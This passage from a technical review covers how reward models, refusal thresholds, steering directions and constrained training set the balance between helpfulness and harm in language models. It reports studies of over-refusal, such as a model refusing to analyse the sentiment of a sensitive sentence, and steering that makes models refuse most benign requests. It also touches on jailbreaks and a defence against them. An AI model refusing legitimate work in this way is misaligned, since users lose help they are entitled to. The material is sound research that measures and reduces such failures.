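Another approach infers the objectives from people's choices between answers. Disagreement between annotators is an obvious clue. Zhong and colleagues point out that two people can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, but disagree on which is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. This would explain why annotators in *Safe RLHF* agreed less often on overall preference than on either quality separately. But they also disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements, so much of the disagreement must come from mistakes or from different ideas of what helpful and harmless mean. Since disagreement can have any of these causes, its rate can't show how many objectives there are.

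#### Principal components

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores the answer by taking a weighted sum of those numbers. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, collected about 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they varied most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate reward model.

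The table shows how often different reward models picked the right answer, using embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The mixtures combine 100 directions, with weights fitted to five examples of the quality in question (15 for safety).

| Quality | Ordinary reward model | Best single component | Mixture of components | Mixture of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | **79.8%** | 78.9% | 71.3% |
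| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | **97.5%** | 90.7% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | **87.1%** | 78.2% |
| Safety | 75.9% | 74.5% | 78.3% | **80.0%** |

The first component was the most accurate overall, at 73.5%, about the same as the ordinary reward model. Later components were much more accurate on particular qualities. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components after seeing the test results, which favours the components. But chance alone doesn't explain these gains, because with about 80 test examples, the best of 100 useless directions would be right about 64% of the time.

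The results for humour, storytelling and user-friendliness are good evidence that one score leaves out things people care about, but the safety results are not. No single component beat the ordinary reward model on safety, and random directions did slightly better than the principal components. With a larger reward model, the mixture of components scored 88.5% on safety, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary model. On this evidence, the extra objectives in preference data mostly concern style.

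The method also can't give a definite number. Accuracy stopped improving at around 100 components, but that doesn't mean people have 100 separate values. The embeddings had 2,048 entries, so the analysis would return 2,048 directions for any large dataset. It orders them by how much the answers vary along each one, which may have little to do with what people care about, and it forces them to be at right angles even though real preferences overlap. For instance, the component weights that suited storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those that suited humour. Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each component measured.

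#### Differences between people

*Low-rank* reward models count the ways in which people's preferences differ. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a few rewards that everyone shares:

reward for user *u* = *w*₁ · φ₁(answer) + … + *w*_K · φ_K(answer)

The shared rewards φ might measure brevity or formality, and each user *u* has their own weights. If a small number K of shared rewards is enough to predict everyone's choices, a few weights can describe each person's preferences. *LoRe* (2025) learns the shared rewards first, then fits only the weights for each new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also chooses which comparisons to show a new user so that it can find their weights quickly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that such methods estimate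 each user's weights in isolation and ignore the uncertainty in them, which matters if the estimate is based on only five or ten comparisons.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious fault in the code released with *LoRe*. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could use these marks to identify the rejected answer without learning anything about preferences. After the researchers fixed this, the model's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the reward model it started from.

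Their own method splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They tested it on two datasets that record who made each choice. From the first, Community Alignment, they took 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. For new users, personal weights fitted to five comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights. The personal parts were no more useful for the 1,029 users they took from PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values.

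A null result like this could mean that people hardly differ or that the method can't detect the differences. Eldagla and colleagues tested the second possibility by altering the PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a sharp division in a dataset of that size. It might still miss weaker differences, or ones that a weighted sum of the embedding can't express.

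Preferences can also be more complex than predictive accuracy suggests. In another test, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with likes and dislikes spread over ten concepts. A single shared direction, with a positive or negative strength for each user, predicted 89% of held-out choices, and accuracy levelled off at four directions. A developer who stopped at one direction would have predicted choices well but missed most of the ways the users differed.

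Names can also make preferences look more complicated than they are. Eldagla and colleagues represented 11 named concepts as directions in the embedding and calculated their effective rank, which equals *k* when a set of directions spreads evenly over *k* dimensions. The effective rank was 3.48, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. A product with 11 sliders built this way would have perhaps three or four that did different things. These directions are not very stable, though. When two different language models wrote the example texts for the same six concepts, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For "repetition" the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions were slightly opposed.

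Even a perfect count of personal differences would not give the number of objectives. The newsroom and the novelists might agree completely about how bad each harm is and still need different settings because they do different work.

### Is one reward enough?

Researchers have long argued about whether one number can represent a goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence could all arise in an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich environment. Many different rewards could lead to the same abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger and one that maximises survival time both need to find nuts and remember where the nuts are. On conflicting goals, they say only that a scalar (single-number) reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

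In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a weighted sum can't reach points in a dent in the front, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities. An agent that receives only the total learns nothing about its parts, so it has no basis for changing its behaviour if its goals change. If it receives each reward separately, it can learn about all of them and switch at once. In the two-harms example, a model trained on one merged harmlessness score would need new training before it could relax privacy alone, while a preference-conditioned model trained on three scores would only need new preference weights.

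Vamplew and colleagues also argue that designers are unlikely to choose the right trade-off at the first attempt, and that priorities change. Philosophers disagree about ethics, and the engineers of a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. They therefore propose a cycle in which the system computes the best policy for every possible trade-off, someone selects one, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the choice. Separate scores would also make mistakes easier to explain, because the overseer could see which objective the system had sacrificed for another.

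Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a scalar is sufficient. They start from someone's preferences between possible outcomes, including gambles, and prove that a scalar reward can represent those preferences if and only if they obey five rules:

- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
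- *Independence*: a preference for A over B stays the same if both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: after a given step, the importance of whatever follows changes only by a factor that depends on that step.

The fifth rule is needed when the reward is given at each step and depends only on that step. The first four are enough when a reward model scores the answer as a whole.

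A minimum average harmlessness score breaks the rule of independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small decision problem, and the pyrotechnics example works the same way. If the minimum is 0.5, a developer who wants as much helpfulness as possible within it prefers a coin flip between refusal and compliance, which averages (0.5, 0.5), to full compliance, which scores (1, 0) and misses the minimum. If the developer then replaces half of each policy's answers with refusals, the coin flip becomes (0.25, 0.75) and full compliance becomes (0.5, 0.5). Both now meet the minimum and the second is more helpful, so the preference reverses, and no single reward could rank all four policies this way.

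Continuity fails when avoiding a harm has absolute priority. If a developer would rather have the model refuse than accept any chance of it handing over a bomb design, then no gamble between a good answer and the bomb design is exactly as good as a refusal. This is the strict order of priorities that Vamplew and colleagues had in mind. In practice, a very large weight on the harm comes close to absolute priority, because it makes the acceptable chance of harm tiny.

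Completeness may be the hardest rule to satisfy here, because it requires the developer to know how much leaked personal information would be as bad as a given amount of violent detail, or at least to be indifferent between them. A developer with no view on the matter isn't indifferent, so no scalar reward represents their preferences.

### One goal or many choices

Bowling and colleagues' theorem applies to one set of preferences, which can include any number of objectives. Someone who cares about helpfulness and 19 kinds of harm, and knows how to weigh them, needs only one reward if their preferences obey the theorem's rules. That reward determines a policy, with nothing left to adjust. The newsroom has one such reward, with weights of 0.33, 0.11 and 0.55, and the novelists have another. The theorem applies to each group separately and gives no reason to think that one reward, or one setting,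 would satisfy both.

Much of the dispute therefore disappears once the two questions are separated. Silver and colleagues were explaining how a single agent could become intelligent, which doesn't require letting anyone choose a trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues are right that merging the objectives into one reward makes the trade-off hard to change later, even if a scalar perfectly describes each user's preferences.

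How many numbers a product needs depends on the choices it offers. A single setting could move the weights in a straight line from the newsroom's to the novelists', serving one at each end. The weights for a school that wants 10% compliance on both kinds of request are not on that line. The product could instead offer all three sets of weights as presets on a menu, and no customer would have to adjust a number. It needs two free numbers only if customers may choose any combination of *p* and *q*.

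## Can one internal direction or refusal threshold serve as the setting?

Most of the settings discussed so far require special training. A developer with a finished model has two options that take less work, activation steering and a refusal threshold, and each gives a single number to adjust.

As a language model reads a prompt, it turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Activation steering adds a fixed list of the same length at one or more layers:

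x′ = x + α · r

Here x is the list of activations, r is the steering direction and α is the strength. Researchers find a direction for refusal by averaging the activations for requests that the model should decline and subtracting the average for benign requests. Raising α makes the model refuse more often.

Adjusting a refusal threshold changes how high a refusal score, such as the probability of Jain and colleagues' refusal marker, must be before the model declines, but does not change the model's activations.

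### Moving along a curve or improving it

A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Signal detection theory measures how readily a model refuses separately from how well it distinguishes the two kinds of request. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal.

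Suppose refusal scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for benign requests and 2 for harmful ones. The table shows what happens at three thresholds, and then what happens if the averages are 3 apart.

| Distance between averages | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | 1 (midpoint) | 84% | 16% |
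| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 (midpoint) | 93% | 7% |

With a distance of 2, changing the threshold moves the model along one curve, where refusing 93% of harmful requests means also refusing 31% of benign ones. With a distance of 3, refusing the same share of harmful requests means refusing only 7% of benign ones. This improvement requires scores that better separate harmful and benign requests, which changing the threshold can't provide.

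The distance and the threshold can both be worked out from refusal rates. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of benign requests refused, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the averages. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint, and a negative value means that the model refuses readily. Refusal rates of 84% and 16% give d′ = 2 and c = 0, while 93% and 31% give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

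In this example, a single threshold reaches every good balance between refusing and answering. Suppose the two kinds of request are equally common, and an operator puts weight *w* on answering benign requests and 1 − *w* on refusing harmful ones. The best threshold is then

d′/2 + log( *w* / (1 − *w*) ) / d′

When d′ is 2, a weight of 0.5 gives a threshold of 1, and a weight of about 0.27 gives a threshold of 0.5. Every threshold is the best one for some weight, so the curve never bends inward.

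The right threshold also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a model using the midpoint threshold refuses 84 of them, along with about 1,570 benign requests. An operator whose users rarely ask for anything harmful may therefore want a much more lenient threshold.

### Curves fitted to real refusals

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, borrow a model from statistical physics to derive a similar curve:

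log( R / (1 − R) ) + log( S / (1 − S) ) = K

R is the share of benign requests answered, and S is the share of harmful requests refused. K, like d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. Moving the threshold changes R and S but should leave K the same.

They checked this on twelve thresholds from Jain and colleagues' experiment, using values read off a published graph. From the strictest threshold to the most lenient, S fell from 98% to 71% and R rose from 37% to 92%. K stayed fairly constant, averaging 3.47 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Converted to d′, eleven of the twelve points fall between 1.9 and 2.2, close to the first example in the table above. This is good evidence that the threshold moved the model along a single curve.

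A follow-up by Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, adds data from RESPECT, a system in which GPT-4o-mini writes the answers and a classifier screens the questions. K averaged 4.23 with a standard deviation of 0.46, a looser fit. When the share of legitimate questions RESPECT answered fell from 89% to 56%, the share of attacks it refused rose from about 95% to 97%. With K fixed at 4.23, the share refused would have risen from 89% to 98%. But the test used only 36 legitimate questions and 100 attacks, and at such high refusal rates, different outcomes on two attacks can change K by more than 1. The data therefore can't show whether RESPECT departs from the formula.

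Yi and colleagues also prove that a model's internal states limit K. If no internal state is more than ten times as likely after a harmful request as after a benign one, or the reverse, K can't exceed 2 · log 10, or about 4.6. A model that answers 90% of benign requests can then refuse at most 92% of harmful ones at any threshold. However, the limit depends on the states that best distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, even if those states are rare. A model could therefore have a very high limit because of a few easily classified requests and still confuse most of the others.

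Operators can also influence refusals through a system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight types of system prompt on 13 models and found that the prompts mostly changed the criterion. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, prompt type accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion but only 8% of the variation in d′. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d′.

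The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering to 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.46, the average for the answering prompts, this change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 82% and refusals of benign ones from 4% to 6%. The results are more reliable for the ten open-weight models, which were tested on 850 requests, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were tested on only 28 to 30.

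These calculations count everything except a refusal as an answer, including a clarifying question or a limited but safe reply. In a separate analysis, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the type of prompt also changed how often models gave such responses. An operator could not tell from a refusal curve whether a setting makes answers to the pyrotechnics question, for example, more cautious.

### Eleven directions and one trade-off

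A model can refuse a request because the request is dangerous, information is missing, or the task is beyond the model's abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate steering directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions for different kinds of refusal had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular, with cosines close to 0. When the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, its cosine with the original was above 0.95. The choice of prompts within each kind is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between kinds.

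Despite these differences, steering along any of the eleven directions had a similar effect. The table shows results for five of them in Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives the shares of harmful and benign requests refused, in that order.

| Kind of refusal used to find the direction | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request treats the model as a person | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
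| Request is incomplete | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |
| Help with crime | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| General safety | 95%, 25% | 97%, 59% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |

The same strength has different effects along different directions, but the trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones are similar. The model refuses 66% of benign requests when the crime direction is set to a strength of 30, and the same share when the direction for treating the model as a person is set to 60. It refuses 98% of harmful requests in the first case and 100% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 harmful requests.

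The evidence for a shared curve is weaker than it may appear from the table. At high strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so all the directions must produce similar results. At lower strengths it already refuses about 90% or more of harmful requests, which leaves little room for the curves to differ.

Joad and colleagues chose test requests so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. At a steering strength of 10, all eleven directions raised refusals of harmful requests to at least 89% and lowered refusals of benign ones to at most 29%. Moving along a single trade-off curve can't do both. Some of the model's original mistakes may have happened by chance and not recurred, or weak steering may have improved its judgement. The case for a shared trade-off therefore depends on the results at strengths of 10 and above.

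The directions did change how the model refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the "treats the model as a person" direction replied that it was an AI and not capable of theft. The incomplete-request direction made it answer that it didn't understand, and the crime direction made it answer that stealing was wrong. In a test with 25 harmful requests per direction, all of Gemma's refusals along the "person" direction cited its own limitations. The styles were less distinct in Llama 3 8B. Its most common type of refusal along the same direction cited safety, and made up only 48% of the total.

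### How many directions can share one curve

Different directions can lead to the same behaviour if refusal depends on a single total. For example, a hypothetical model has only two activations and refuses when their sum exceeds 4. A harmful request produces activations of (2, 1), which sum to 3, and a benign one produces (1, 0), which sum to 1.

| Steering | Harmful request | Benign request | Result |
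|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), sum 3 | (1, 0), sum 1 | answers both |
| Add 2 to the first activation | (4, 1), sum 5 | (3, 0), sum 3 | refuses only the harmful request |
| Add 2 to the second activation | (2, 3), sum 5 | (1, 2), sum 3 | refuses only the harmful request |
| Add 4 to either activation | sum 7 | sum 5 | refuses both |

The two steering directions are at right angles, but each raises every sum by the same amount. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so both directions move the model along the same curve. The model could still use the individual activations to choose its words, for example citing safety when the first is larger and a lack of information when the second is larger. In a real model, later layers do much more than add up activations, so steering may only roughly match a change in threshold.

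Joad and colleagues found signs of such a shared mechanism using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features (out of 16,384) most strongly associated with refused harmful requests rather than answered benign ones. In each of the three layers examined, nearly 900 features appeared on all eleven lists. Some of this overlap may arise because ten of the eleven kinds were compared with the same pool of benign requests. But steering with ten of the top features produced the same kind of trade-off, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

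### How many directions steering needs

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably, beyond which adding more helps little. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One direction was enough to steer refusals that come from safety training. Several ways of calculating it gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits the findings of Joad and colleagues. A steering dimensionality of one therefore means that a single direction is enough, though many different directions may work.

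By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control refusal when a model had been instructed to refuse everything. In Qwen2.5 3B, some interventions also made the text incoherent, perhaps because the directions overlapped with ones needed for other purposes. This seems to conflict with the finding that one direction can produce refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests. However, Wang and colleagues studied refusals made under instruction and set a harder test, requiring the same directions to both increase and decrease refusal.

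A steering dimensionality of one also doesn't show that the refusals are appropriate. Wang and colleagues tested whether a direction could increase refusals on 50 harmless queries. They counted each coherent refusal as a success, so a setting that made the model coherently refuse every request would get a perfect score.

### Mistaken refusals look different inside the model

To improve the curve, a developer has to reduce mistaken refusals without losing correct ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a difference between the two inside Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a refusal as a mistake if the task was legitimate and only the text in it was sensitive. For example, the model might refuse to analyse the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?"

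The refusal direction was nearly the same across tasks when the model refused correctly, but it varied by task when the model refused by mistake. Activations for mistaken refusals also varied along more dimensions, and their average direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals. The model's activations for mistakenly refused requests were close to those for requests of the same type that it answered, such as other translations.

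Joad and colleagues found an even weaker overlap in Gemma 2 9B. They compared the direction from answered benign requests to refused benign ones with the direction from answered benign requests to refused harmful ones, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, using a single correction for every task weakened correct refusals more than mistaken ones, while a correction that depended on the task was more selective. But the main dataset had only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers extended the analysis to seven more tasks, but it is still unknown how many directions an assistant with millions of users would need.

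Using more directions inside the model doesn't require giving the operator more numbers to adjust. A developer could combine many task-specific directions into one score that separates harmful requests from benign ones more accurately, then let the operator set one threshold on that score.

Training can also improve the trade-off curve. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on explanations for refusing, without the usual refusal statement, answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Joad and colleagues describe this method as preserving safety. If so, the gain did not come simply from a more lenient threshold.

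### One strength or two numbers

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Its two adjustable numbers set how many sparse-autoencoder features are shifted and how strongly. Good protection often required shifting tens or hundreds of features.

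The researchers compared this two-number method with ordinary steering, which adjusts only strength, on four models and thirteen attacks. Using two numbers gave finer control over the balance between safety and general usefulness. With strength alone, small changes in the permitted loss of usefulness sometimes caused abrupt jumps in the results, particularly on Llama 3.1 8B.

Assogba and colleagues' method involves two numbers, the number of features and the strength, but users don't necessarily need a setting for each. As with the two strengths in Liang and colleagues' Preference Vector method, there are still only two scores to balance. Assogba and colleagues limit how far any measure of usefulness may fall, then pick the number of features and the strength that give the most safety within that limit. An operator could adjust the limit and let software choose the other two numbers.

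The choice of features matters as well as how many numbers can be adjusted. Cruder feature selection on Llama 3.1 8B left the defence with high safety but low usefulness. The usefulness score combined knowledge, instruction following and fluency, but did not directly count refusals of benign requests, so the defence's trade-off may differ from the one shown in the refusal curves above.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, studied a strength that acts on output probabilities instead of activations. It mixes in the predictions of a small safety model:

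p(token) = p₀(token) + α · [ p₁(token) − p₀(token) ]

where p₀ comes from the main model and p₁ from the safety model. No fixed α gave both high safety and high usefulness. At high values, attacks rarely succeeded, but scores for mathematics and for answering benign requests fell. At low values, further reductions in α added little usefulness and cost more and more safety.

Any real trade-off has this property, so the result doesn't show that a second fixed number would help. A better way to separate risky prompts from safe ones could help. Shen and colleagues' method has the main model rate each prompt's risk before answering, then sets α to 0.1 or 0.9 based on that rating.

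## Does one setting suit every prompt and every user?

Whether a single number can suit every prompt depends on what the number controls. Shen and colleagues vary the strength of their safety model from prompt to prompt, which might suggest that no single number can. A number that sets a uniform degree of caution does give every prompt the same kind of answer, such as a partial one. But if the number sets how much helpfulness one unit of harm cancels, the same setting can lead to a full answer on one prompt and a refusal on another.

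### One price, two different answers

Suppose an assistant gets one homework question and one dangerous request. Each possible answer has a made-up score for help and another for harm.

| Request | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework question | help 10, harm 1 | help 6, harm 0.5 | help 0, harm 0 |
| Dangerous request | help 10, harm 50 | help 4, harm 5 | help 0, harm 0 |

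When harm has a weight of 1, each answer's score is its help minus its harm. For the homework question, the full answer scores 9, the partial answer 5.5 and the refusal 0. For the dangerous request, they score −40, −1 and 0. The assistant therefore answers the homework question in full and refuses the dangerous request, for a total help of 10 and a total harm of 1. Partial answers to both would give the same total help, but a total harm of 5.5.

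| Price of harm | Homework question | Dangerous request | Total help | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | full | full | 20 | 51 |
| 0.13 to 0.8 | full | partial | 14 | 6 |
| 0.8 to 8 | full | refusal | 10 | 1 |
| 8 to 12 | partial | refusal | 6 | 0.5 |
| Above 12 | refusal | refusal | 0 | 0 |

No fixed rate for trading help against harm leads to partial answers in both cases. A training weight already sets such a rate. With weight *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on avoiding harm, one unit of harm cancels (1 − *w*)/*w* units of help, so the rate is 1 when *w* = 0.5.

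### Why every prompt should have the same price

Suppose a developer wants as much total help as possible without exceeding a limit on total harm. The developer picks a price λ and chooses, for each prompt, the answer with the highest value of help − λ · harm. Call the resulting totals H\* and C\*. Any other set of answers, with total help H and total harm C, must satisfy

H − λC ≤ H\* − λC\*

because the developer already chose the best answer to each prompt at that price. Rearranging gives

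H ≤ H\* − λ(C\* − C)

If the other answers cause no more harm than the chosen ones, C\* − C is not negative, so H can't exceed H\*. The chosen answers therefore give the most help possible when harm is limited to C\*.

Weighting harm differently for different prompts would waste help. Suppose one unit of harm counts as much as one unit of help on medical questions and five units on legal ones, and answers can change by small amounts. Removing one unit of harm from the medical answers loses about one unit of help, and allowing one more unit of harm in the legal answers gains about five. Total harm stays the same and total help rises by about four units.

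Hugh Everett published the general version of this argument in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. His method works for any scores and any set of choices. Every solution it finds is correct, but it doesn't find one for every limit. In the example, if the limit on harm is 50.5 and each request gets a fixed answer, the best choice is a partial answer to the homework question and a full answer to the dangerous request, which gives a help score of 16. No weight on harm selects that pair, because it lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, where a random mix of answers would again do better.

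### Learning the price in training

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this idea to language models. Its researchers wanted every response to be safe, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harm instead. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The cost model learned both from comparisons and from labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between the two. The quantity to maximise is

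average helpfulness − λ · (average cost + *d*)

where *d* sets how strict the limit is. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. The developer therefore sets the limit, and training finds one price for all prompts.

After three rounds of this training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also brought new data and retrained scoring models, and later rounds added new attack prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the learned weight on harmlessness alone. A more direct test compared the learned weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much, and weights of 0.5 or less reduced harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse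 than the learned weight.

Despite that result, the multiplier λ can stay fixed throughout training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that once the right λ is known, the constrained problem becomes ordinary training with that value. The right λ can be calculated in advance. With a KL penalty, the best achievable value on a prompt is β log Z, as in the earlier derivation. Averaging this over prompts and adding λ times the limit gives a convex function of λ, which is lowest at the right value. The advantage in *Safe RLHF* therefore probably came from smoother training, from a good value of λ between those tested, or from noise in GPT-4's judgements of the results.

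Unlike a fixed weight on harm, a limit on average harm also has the drawback that its effect depends on the mix of prompts. In the example, an average limit of 3 allows a total harm of 6, enough for a partial answer to the dangerous request. But if only one request in 50 were dangerous, full answers to every request would cause an average harm of just under 2. The limit would then permit complete instructions for the dangerous request, while a weight of 1 would still lead to a refusal.

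*Safe RLHF* also doesn't guarantee that the finished model stays within its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes, without retraining it.

### Floors instead of weights

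*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) objects to preference weights because users can't easily tell what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Its method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It measures each objective by how often raters would prefer the model's responses to those of a comparison policy. A harmlessness minimum of 0.6 therefore means that raters would prefer the model's responses on harmlessness in at least 60% of comparisons.

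If *p*(*y*) is the chance that response *y* wins on helpfulness and *q*(*y*) the chance that it wins on harmlessness, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · exp( [*p*(*y*) + λ · *q*(*y*)] / τ )

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. During training, λ rises when harmlessness is below its floor. This is again a weighted sum with one price for every prompt, and each additional floor adds another price. MOPO thus changes how the developer states the preference, but leaves the number of free choices the same.

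Developers rarely know in advance which floors a policy can reach, so MOPO periodically resets each floor to a fraction of the score that an earlier version of the policy reached. It also uses a deliberately low estimate of each score that has a floor, so that errors in a small dataset are less likely to hide a violation.

Agnihotri and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that MOPO dominates its rivals. With three objectives on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.23). On another model, OpenChat, MOPO led PARM on both helpfulness (0.43 to 0.38) and harmlessness (0.41 to 0.37), but these leads were similar in size to the standard deviations, which were between 0.03 and 0.06.

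### Users who disagree about harm

Even if one weight on harm suits every prompt, different users may need different weights. The weight can stay the same, though, when users differ only in facts that affect the expected harm. If the dangerous request came from a verified professional, the expected harm of a full answer might fall from 50 to 5. With a weight of 1, the full answer would then score 5 and beat a refusal. The scientist and the child in Tuan and colleagues' example, who ask the same question about a potion, may differ in this way.

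Other differences concern values. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused a sexually explicit request outright. One trained with equal weights declined to write explicit content but offered a romantic scene instead. Adults can reasonably disagree about which reply is better.

Suppose a graphic description scores 4 for help and 5 for harm, and all the harm is distress to the reader. A user who gives that distress a weight of 0.5 values the description at 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, while one who gives it a weight of 2 values it at 4 − 2 × 5 = −6. With a shared weight of 1, the model refuses both, so the more tolerant user loses a description they would have valued and nobody gains. If each user could set the weight, both would get the response they prefer.

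When a developer can't ask each user, an average rating can hide the disagreement. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose between candidate answers with a score that gives extra weight to low ratings:

−(1/*b*) · log( average of e^(−*b* · rating) )

If half the raters give an answer 9 and the other half give it 1, its average is 5. With *b* = 1 its score is 1.7, so an answer that everyone rates 4.5 beats it. Choosing the second answer protects the people who would dislike the divisive one, but those who would have loved it get a mediocre answer. Giving each user their own setting could serve both groups.

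#### When someone else bears the harm

A user's own price is the wrong one for harm to other people. A bomb-maker would set it to zero, and in the example any price below 0.13 produces complete instructions. Charging separately for the two kinds of harm avoids this:

help − λ₁ · (harm to the user) − λ₂ · (harm to others)

The developer can fix λ₂ and let the user adjust λ₁ within limits, so the user still has only one number to set even though the formula has two weights. Using separate weights requires a model that can tell who would be harmed, which the usual labels don't include. Different categories of harm to others may also need different weights, as they did for the newsroom and the novelists.

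### Harms that no amount of help should buy

With a weight of 1 on harm, an answer with a harm of 50 becomes acceptable once its help exceeds 50. Raising the weight only raises the help required, so a developer who wants to rule out a harm completely needs a limit on the harm in each response.

A KL penalty makes this harder, because the trained model keeps some probability on every answer the starting model could give. If β = 1 and the starting model gives all three answers equally often, the trained model still partially answers the dangerous request 27% of the time when the weight on harm is 1. Raising the weight to 2.2 reduces this to about 0.1%, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

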